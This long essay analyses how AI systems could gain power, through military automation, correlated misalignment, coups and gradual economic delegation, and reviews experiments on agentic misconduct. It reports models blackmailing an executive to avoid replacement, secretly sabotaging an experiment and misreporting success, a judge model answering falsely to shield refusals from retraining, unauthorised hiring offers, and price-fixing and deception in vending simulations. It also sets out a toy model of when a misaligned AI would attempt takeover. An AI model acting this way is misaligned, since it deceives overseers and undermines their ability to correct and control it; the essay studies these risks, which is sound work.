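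Machines that always obey would remove that safeguard. Air forces are already developing drones that take orders from the pilot of a nearby aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. Torges sees no reason in principle why automation could not move up the chain of command until one person commands a fully automated force. Each human removed from the chain leaves fewer points that a hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI would have to compromise to control a decisive share of the force.

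A takeover is more likely to succeed if AI systems tend to be misaligned together. As an invented example, suppose a country runs its forces on ten AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and any six could defeat the other four. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least six are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten are copies of one model, it is 1 in 10. The expected number of misaligned systems is one in both cases. The independent systems are more likely to include at least one misaligned system, with a chance of about 65 percent, but the aligned systems would almost always outnumber the misaligned ones.

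Real armed forces are somewhere between these extremes. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Pentagon has cleared eight companies to supply AI for its classified networks, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier. Eight suppliers are better than one, but their systems may not fail independently. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and if the usual methods tend to produce a certain unintended goal, that goal could appear in the systems of all eight suppliers. The same is true for companies that buy AI from different suppliers to spread the risk.

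Cotra goes further and suggests that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they wanted different things. They would have to find each other, communicate in secret and agree on how to divide what they gained, and either could betray the other to its own government. That sounds difficult, but Carlsmith is less hopeful about preventing a group of AI systems with different values from gaining decisive power together than about preventing any single AI from doing so. There is some evidence that AI agents can organise themselves. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents secretly set up a way to communicate and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) says this made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines. But those agents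 all belonged to one company, so they did not have to negotiate with a rival's agents.

Torges proposes safeguards borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons. Armed forces could authenticate orders cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and require more than one party to agree before the force acts. He expects commanders to accept the first two because they protect commanders' own control, and to resist the third because it restricts that control. The limit on reach looks the most useful against a misaligned AI. Authentication does little good if the AI is authorized to give the orders.

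### When an attempt starts to pay

Access can affect whether an AI attempts a takeover, as well as whether the attempt would succeed. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI in that position hardly needs to consider failure. It can also choose a plan that avoids what it is unwilling to do. For example, if its training has given it a strong aversion to killing, it can choose one of the many plans that involve no killing.

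If the assumption is false, the AI has a harder choice, because a takeover attempt might well fail. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, an aversion to hacking and lying might be enough to stop it, even if fairly crude training produced that aversion. A position of authority weakens this protection by adding another route, since an AI that would never break into a weapons system might be willing to use one it already runs.

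In a simplified version of Carlsmith's comparison, let *p* be the AI's chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *B* be the values it places on success, on failure and on continued obedience. The AI makes an attempt if the average result of trying is better than the result of obeying:

**p × S + (1 − p) × F > B**

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and continued obedience 0.3. The formula then reduces to *p* > 0.3, so an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. Suppose also that the AI has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. A fairly capable AI would have a 5 percent chance of success without access to weapons and a 40 percent chance with it. A far stronger AI would have a 90 percent chance without access and a 95 percent chance with it.

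| | Chance of success | Does a misaligned AI try? | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly capable AI, no access | 0.05 | No | 0% |
| Fairly capable AI, with access | 0.40 | Yes | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% |
| Far stronger AI, no access | 0.90 | Yes | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% |
| Far stronger AI, with access | 0.95 | Yes | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |

All of the risk from the fairly capable AI comes from its access. For the far stronger AI, access adds half a percentage point to an already large risk. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether giving AI such positions matters. People who worry mainly about superintelligence are thinking of the bottom two rows, while people who worry about AI systems of roughly human ability are thinking of the top two.

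The sudden jump from 0 to 4 percent comes from giving every misaligned AI the same cutoff. If the value of obedience could instead be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the chance of an attempt would equal the chance of success. Access would then raise the risk from 0.025 to 1.6 percent for the fairly capable AI, and from 8.1 to about 9 percent for the stronger one. The risk would rise gradually rather than suddenly, but access would still make more difference to the weaker AI.

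Several other assumptions matter more. The example assumes that the AI knows its odds of success and calculates whether trying is worth the risk. Carlsmith makes a similar assumption for convenience, but says it is very far from obvious that AI systems will decide things this way. An overconfident AI might try when its chance of success is only 5 percent, and usually fail. The example also gives failure a value of zero. If the AI valued failure at −0.5 because it expected its developers to delete or retrain it, the cutoff would rise to about 53 percent, and the fairly capable AI would not try even with access. Finally, the example doesn't let the AI wait for better odds.

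The example also assumes that access changes neither the 10 percent nor the 0.3. The second assumption is doubtful because an AI with an important job, like the employee with authority to sign payments, may have more to lose. If access raised the value of obedience to 0.45, a 40 percent chance of success would no longer be enough. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that seizing power by violence or unlawful means has serious drawbacks, and that people with very different values live together without constantly trying to overthrow each other. An AI that can grow rich by trading might also prefer not to seize power. But people mostly tolerate one another when nobody is strong enough to win easily, which is no longer the case once one party is given the weapons.

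### War as a reason to hand over more

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang propose that wars outside the great powers make government leaders feel more threatened, and that threatened leaders place more value on speed, scale and autonomy in their weapons. These leaders would then be willing to give AI systems riskier capabilities and access.

Kempkey and colleagues add that if a misaligned system could act without human approval, signs of misalignment might go unnoticed for longer, because nobody would be checking its decisions one by one. Signs that people did notice might also be harder to respond to in a conflict zone, where it may be unclear whether an AI or an enemy caused a failure, and there may be no one with both the legal authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

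They have little confidence in this argument and consider it a priority for further work. They say evidence is still needed that war creates a sense of threat and that a sense of threat leads to riskier access. The argument also depends on smaller countries and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that an unpredictable weapon is most dangerous to its owner during a war, so commanders might become more cautious about new systems. AI might also strengthen a weak government by keeping better records and reducing corruption. They are not sure that war would add much to the pressure that ordinary commercial and military competition will produce anyway.

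### Steckler's reply

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks that people in AI safety greatly underestimate how hard it would be for an AI to gain armed power. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) criticizes a scenario that Cotra described in August 2026. In her scenario, companies hand more and more work to AI agents until a rogue group of agents controls an AI company and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend on those systems, so the agents can seize power by force.

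Steckler grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI wants to do this. He then sets out three routes to armed power, which an AI could combine:

- It could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had built and handed to AI.
- It could make its own weapons, by building automated factories, taking over existing ones, or persuading enough people to do the work.
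- It could convince armed forces not to fight, by threatening or persuading their leaders to order them to stand down, or by gaining control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared resist.

The first route is difficult because so much military equipment is out of any AI's reach. The United States has more than 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. This equipment is generally locked up, offline and operated by people. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

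Today's "AI-enabled" drones do little to change this. Pilots fly most of them, the AI inside is narrow rather than a general-purpose model, and somebody has to switch each drone on or load it onto a catapult. To become vulnerable, the military would have to replace much of what it has with technology that is still theoretical.

The US military would probably be slow to put AI in such positions. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after the machine gun had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the system that passed on nuclear orders still ran on 8-inch floppy disks, which date from the 1970s. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, identifies eight bottlenecks to adopting AI.

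Steckler accepts that an AI might get past any one of these obstacles, but he mainly argues that it would have to get past all of them, so the combined chance is small. He adds that this would take a long time, during which the world would grow more alert to the danger. He still thinks poorly controlled military AI is a serious and immediate threat. He wants campaigners to concentrate on it, partly because many measures against it would also make a takeover less likely, and partly because generals and politicians tend to dismiss stories about takeovers.

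Much of this is compatible with Khursheed and Turner's argument. They consider what would happen if armed forces handed over their weapons to AI, while Steckler mostly doubts that armed forces will do so. His essay is good evidence that the threshold is high today. But if human crews and the lack of internet connections protect the weapons, then replacing the crews and connecting the weapons would remove that protection and lower the threshold.

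The first route may also depend less on drones than it seems to. Crews who would never hand their helicopters to an AI will still fly where they are ordered to. If AI systems come to write and pass on those orders, a misaligned system could send crewed units to the wrong place at the wrong time. It would find it harder to get them to attack their own capital, because the crews would know something was wrong.

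Torges's examples are also all American, and other governments may have stronger reasons to automate. An article in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that authoritarian regimes are attracted to autonomous weapons because they are running short of recruits and because their soldiers may one day turn against them. Such regimes might adopt these weapons to remove the safeguard Torges describes, which is that soldiers can refuse orders.

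### Do the obstacles compound?

The combined chance depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose Steckler's first route requires five things: armed forces buy autonomous weapons in large numbers, connect them to networks, run them on general-purpose models, remove the human crews and give up the means of overriding them. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance. (These numbers are also invented.) If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000.

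Now suppose that all five steps depend on whether there is an arms race in military AI, which has a 20 percent chance. Each step has an 80 percent chance if there is an arms race and a 5 percent chance if there isn't. Each step considered alone still has a 20 percent chance, as before. But the chance of all five is now about 6.6 percent, or roughly 1 in 15, which is about 200 times what it was.

Steckler's obstacles do seem to share causes. Torges points out that once a rival has automated its forces, a country may feel it has to match them. That pressure would push the country to buy automated systems, connect them and remove human crews all at once. A long war could have the same effect. The cavalry kept its horses through two decades of peace and gave them up during the Second World War. Progress in AI is another shared cause, because a more capable AI would be more attractive to generals,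 more useful to engineers designing new weapons, and more dangerous if it turned against its owners.

Kempkey and colleagues met the same difficulty, because several of their routes from small wars to catastrophe share drivers, such as the spread of AI to new groups, shorter decision times and the erosion of international norms. They warn that treating the routes separately understates the danger where the routes reinforce one another, and counts it more than once where they share a cause. They do not try to work out which effect is larger.

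Some of the links between the obstacles support Steckler's conclusion. Officers may insist on a better override for a vehicle because they have removed its crew. A frightening accident could make generals reluctant to take any of the five steps. Delay also supports his conclusion, because each year that armed forces spend on procurement gives researchers another year to improve alignment. But his three routes are alternatives, so an obstacle that blocks one may leave the other two open. The combined chance is probably small for the next few years, as he says, but not nearly as small as it would be if the obstacles were independent, so the delay seems a better reason for reassurance than multiplying the probabilities.

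### Early failures as warnings

Access to such positions might tempt an AI to attempt a takeover too soon and fail. That could alert people while AI was still weak enough to defeat, in which case some access might be safer than none.

Suppose that limited access gives the invented AI from before a 35 percent chance of success, just above its cutoff. If there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is misaligned, the risk of takeover is 3.5 percent and the chance of a failed attempt is 6.5 percent. Suppose also that without early access, the AI would behave well until it was far stronger and then have a 90 percent chance of success, which makes the risk 9 percent. If people always learn enough from a failed attempt to prevent another, early access reduces the total risk from 9 percent to 3.5 percent. If they never learn, the AI tries again later with a 90 percent chance of success, and the total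 risk is about 9.4 percent.

This is a weak argument for handing over weapons. It works only if a much stronger misaligned AI is coming and only a failed attempt will prepare people for it, and the example assumes both. The AI must also be impatient, because a patient one would turn down a 35 percent chance now if it expected a 90 percent chance later, though an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might not get a later chance. Researchers could also get a warning without giving an AI real weapons, by putting it in a simulated position of power and watching what it does. This poses no risk to anyone, provided the AI believes the simulation is real.

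People have sometimes learned from failures of this kind and taken away a system's access. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot was a simple automated system with no goals of its own, and the humans supposedly supervising it did not fully understand what it was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took it offline (CNAS, 2026).

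Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see something similar in the Hugging Face incident, in which agents tried to find out how a test would grade them. Their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for people to notice. The subtitle of *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel's (2026) interview about the same incident, is less reassuring: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Agents that are better at hiding may give no warning at all, and the incidents caused by clumsier agents would then be the only warnings people had.

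Warnings can also be ignored. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026, The Intercept) describes a military AI error that nearly led to a clash between two nuclear powers. Biddle complained that the technology industry was too busy imagining other doomsdays to pay attention. The AI was not trying to gain power, but an attempt that failed early might look very similar, and the officers in charge would have good reason to call it a mistake.

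## Theory: how control could pass to AI with no takeover attempt

People could gradually lose control to AI without any takeover attempt, through a long series of decisions to delegate, each made for a sensible reason. This is most likely to start with company decisions, because a company can delegate them without buying robots, and competition gives it a reason to.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility in *What failure looks like* (2019) because he doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) explained how competition could drive the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from the economy to culture and government.

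### One firm, step by step

A hypothetical company makes refrigerators for shops. It sells $100 million worth a year and spends $96 million. Its 40 buyers choose suppliers, negotiate prices and decide how much steel to keep in stock.

At first, an AI drafts a refrigerator manufacturer's purchase orders and a buyer approves each one. Then the company lets the AI place small orders without approval, and later large ones, because it reacts to price changes faster than a buyer can. The company's costs fall by $3 million. Within a couple of years every other manufacturer has done the same, and competition pushes the price of refrigerators down by 3 percent.

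| $ million a year | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm delegates | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Only this firm delegates | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Every firm delegates | 97 | 93 | 4 |
| Every firm except this one delegates | 97 | 96 | 1 |

Shops now pay less for refrigerators. The owners earn what they earned before, but they would lose most of that income if they stopped using the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker using hand looms to compete with industrial looms.

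Next, people's purchasing skills fade. Managers who expect AI to do the buying have no reason to train junior buyers, and young people have no reason to learn the trade. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before AI can do the whole job. Eight years later, most of the 40 buyers have left, and the head of purchasing signs a monthly summary that the AI writes. The suppliers use AI too, and their systems and the company's agree on thousands of small contracts a day that no person reads.

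The board becomes uneasy and considers taking the decisions back. This would have been easy in the AI's first year, when the buyers still worked there. Now it would cut profit to $1 million a year, and recruiting and training new buyers might cost another $5 million, leaving a $4 million loss in the first year after the change. The inexperienced buyers would also be negotiating against AI systems. So the board instead buys a better monitoring system, which also runs on AI.

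The board could still switch off the AI purchasing system, but doing so would harm the company more than the board is willing to accept. Companies depend on electricity in much the same way without being controlled by it, but the AI makes decisions that people used to make.

The example assumes that the AI is better at buying than people are. If it made expensive mistakes, competition would favour companies that kept their human buyers. A company with large profits or few rivals could also delegate less and stay in business.

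### From one firm to an economy

Christiano mainly worries that AI will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, than goals that are hard to measure, such as doing customers good. Profitable choices often benefit customers too, but an AI that searches harder for profit will find more of the ones that don't. The refrigerator company's AI might discover that lobbying against an energy-efficiency rule costs less than making an efficient refrigerator.

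People would notice some of these problems and correct them. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for people to correct without more AI. He thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy has served people fairly well because it has depended on their work and spending. Labour receives about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and people would have less to spend. People's influence could shrink even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

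In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of economic power falls. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The harsher version would require people to lose their income from investments and government benefits as well as their wages.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes. They compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception because it was a democracy long before it found oil, and today's democracies would also start with their institutions in place. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Norway still needs its people to work and pay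 taxes.

### Workers and soldiers who can refuse

Replacing people with AI also removes their ability to refuse to take part. Torges made this point about soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues extend it to officials and police. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or let a revolution succeed. Employees have a smaller version of this power. A company's buyer can refuse to deal with a supplier that uses forced labour, or tell a journalist about it.

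A great deal has sometimes depended on one person. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

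*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow this kind of disobedience. It also suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control. But human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, because two of the three officers were ready to fire and soldiers have carried out many atrocities.

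### Control by a few people

If AI replaces people who could refuse orders, a few people could also use it to take control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, but that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all.

A president could openly demand loyalty from military robots by insisting that they obey the commander-in-chief, and a government in a hurry might not settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could also have its AI systems secretly build a loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached systems that the army buys. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

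Automating part of an army could be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Automation could remove that protection.

A coup of this kind leaves a person in charge of an AI that does what they want, while a gradual loss of control might leave nobody in charge, including the chief executives who delegated the decisions. Most citizens would have no say in either case, but the remedies differ. Making AI more obedient might help the refrigerator company a little, but it would help a dictator a great deal. Giving governments more power to restrict AI in business could slow gradual disempowerment, but it could also increase the power an ambitious president could seize.

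Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure no single person can command enough of it to seize power. The first measure would restore the ability to refuse orders by building it into the machines. But an AI that can refuse its commander has some power over that commander, which a misaligned AI could misuse. Torges's idea of requiring more than one party to approve an order avoids this problem, as long as the parties are independent.

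A coup could also end with AI in control. Forethought points out that a leader might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that those systems could then seize power from the leader.

### Could owners and voters take control back?

Owners and voters would keep their legal rights while gradually losing control. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers without losing their companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that company law encourages this because managers can respond to unforeseen events. It also predicts that full automation without human oversight may become common in some fields, and that managers' legal duties of loyalty and care would then matter less.

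Legal ownership gives people less control when they can't tell what their company is doing. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. People who lose power this way may still keep their wealth, as many of those families did for generations.

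Voters might do better than shareholders because they can change the rules for every company at once. If a law required every refrigerator maker to use human buyers, none would lose business to a domestic rival by obeying, though foreign manufacturers might undercut them all. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI systems and owned by people, accepts that AI might come to control much of the economy. It argues that the protections against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political.

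*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that rights to own property and make contracts protect people only while the AI gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking the deal. It grants that laws would be enough if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage, but it is hard to explain why the AI would keep obeying them. Developers might succeed in training AI to care about the law for its own sake, but people would then be relying on the AI's values rather than on their own power.

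### Could people reverse the delegation?

People can hire buyers again, and countries can repeal bad policies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation is not permanent disempowerment while people keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The refrigerator company kept its decision rights but let its alternative to the AI disappear. It could have kept a few buyers' skills current by giving them a tenth of the orders, which would cost perhaps $300,000 a year if the savings are proportional to the AI's share of orders. The company could afford that, but an owner who cares only about this year's profit would be tempted to cut it.

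In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people who delegated their work to AI would eventually be unable to reverse this delegation. If they had handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no alternative workforce, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. The lack of an alternative workforce could be a problem even with perfectly obedient AI, while the second obstacle requires AI systems that resist.

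Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens the loss of human control but leaving out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or influence are likely to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

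This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but it addresses the pressure on any one company less well. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when fewer people might see a reason for it. Countries that held back could also fall behind the others, though they could avoid some of that disadvantage by agreeing to hold back together.

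### Could AI advice make people better at deciding?

AI could also help the board understand the company. An AI adviser that explained the purchasing system's choices and pointed out its mistakes might give the directors more control than they had when they relied on 40 buyers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI representatives that argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting a policy's effects.

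The benefit depends on whether people keep checking the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning what it says. A safety test before release could show that no single answer does much harm and still miss this risk, because the user's trust grows later. Experiments can help show how readily people over-trust machines.

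AI advice could also concentrate power among a few people. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the same two AI companies. Users would get worse at thinking for themselves, and the companies' owners would gain influence over all of them.

### How much depends on the positions

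Gradual loss of control almost by definition requires people to hand positions over to AI, because it happens through delegating too much. Writers disagree about whether a sudden takeover also requires such positions. Karnofsky and Ord thought that an AI could gain power by other means, while Lee doubted that it could do so without machines in the physical world.

The condition is almost, but not quite, a defining one, because an AI can have influence without formal authority, as a trusted adviser does. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI companions and AI-made entertainment could change what people want.

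The speed of AI progress affects which route matters more. Christiano notes that if AI improves very fast, it is less likely to spread widely through the economy before a crisis. The same problems could then arise inside a single AI company, where a takeover would depend less on what other companies had delegated to AI. Slower progress would give companies and governments more time to become dependent on AI.

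Gradual delegation could also make a takeover easier. In the second half of his essay, Christiano describes influence-seeking AI systems that, like those in Karnofsky's scenario, behave well as long as doing so benefits them. They could stop once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Generals might then find that the machines ignored an order and that their means of responding depended on the same machines. This would be a seizure of power, but people would already have handed the AI systems most of what they seized.

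## Experiments: AI models in charge of company tasks

Researchers have given AI models jobs at fictional companies to test whether they act against their employers. They have also put models in charge of simulated businesses and a few real shops. These experiments show little about whether an AI's attempt to gain power would succeed, because a model running a shop can at worst ruin that shop.

### Blackmail by email

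The best-known of these tests is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covered 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model handles a company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails it processes show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair.

Many of the models threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he dropped the plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

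Anthropic also varied the model's reasons for acting. In some versions the company was abandoning the goal it had given the model, and in others it planned to replace the model. Either of these ordinary business decisions was enough to lead some models to do harm. When Anthropic removed both, the models could still read the emails and send messages, but none blackmailed anyone, so access alone did not cause the blackmail.

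In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

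Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining a similar temptation reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3 percent. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

That result is less reassuring for models trained on close copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can improve the score without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

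*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios on newer models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to send confidential files to a competitor. The blackmail results were harder to interpret, because some answers were cut off at the length limit while the model still seemed to be refusing. The scenarios had been public for a year, and *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

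### New scenarios in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote such scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. One AI model played the people in the scenario, and another scored what happened.

In the first scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that it thinks will harm another model, and its managers overrule it. In the second, an assistant works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. In the third, an assistant at an AI company discovers that the company is about to exaggerate the safety of a new model, and the company's leaders tell the assistant to drop the matter.

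| Runs out of 20 | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Altered records to hide the payment | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Altering the records is mostly a case of obeying the wrong person, because the founder asked for it. Interfering with the experiment is closer to the danger in Karnofsky's scenario. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the truth only when a manager asked precise questions. It did this to protect another model and did not try to gain power. But if an AI secretly undoes decisions that overrule it, its managers have lost some control over it,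 whatever its reasons.

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until certain models failed, so these rates do not predict how often models misbehave at work, and the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. A rate of zero is also weak evidence of good behavior, because a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have about a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without misbehaving.

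They also ran a more tightly controlled test, in which a model had to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The right answer was always no, because the other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74 percent of the time when the researchers told it that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models. When they changed only the stated consequence, telling it that developers would use a "yes" for this purpose instead, it was wrong 3 percent of the time.

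Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, between 1 and 14 percent, but all the refusals came from a Claude model and concerned matters that Claude models tend to care about. Giving Opus 4.8 an explicit option to decline reduced its rate of wrong answers to 17 percent.

This is a small example of misaligned systems failing together. Companies increasingly use AI to check other AI's work, and if both have the same objection, the checker may not report it.

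### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, posed as its wholesaler.

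Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which staff had requested as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to email the company's security staff when people questioned this.

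The shop did better in its second phase. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely ended after Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. It turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, while refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A company that appoints one copy of a model to supervise another may get much less supervision than it expects.

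The two AI managers also nearly signed a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. After a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee had won the position, and the people running the project had to step in. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system talked it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

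Almost all of these failures happened because the AI was too eager to please. An AI that gives away its stock to anyone who offers a persuasive reason isn't plotting to take over, but someone who wanted to misuse it could easily get it to help.

### Price-fixing in a simulation

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and averages each model's result over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

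More capable models have often behaved badly in the Arena. Futurism reported that, in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes results that Andon Labs published at the end of July. Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 and invented bids from rival suppliers to get better prices. It was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without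 being asked, and offered rivals discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

That last scheme resembles a very small attempt to gain power, because an AI with a profit goal found it useful to control its competitors and tried to do so. However, the models had instructions to make money and faced no effective penalty for cheating, so much of this behavior could be excessive obedience. A real owner would probably be happy with the wholesale business unless competition authorities intervened.

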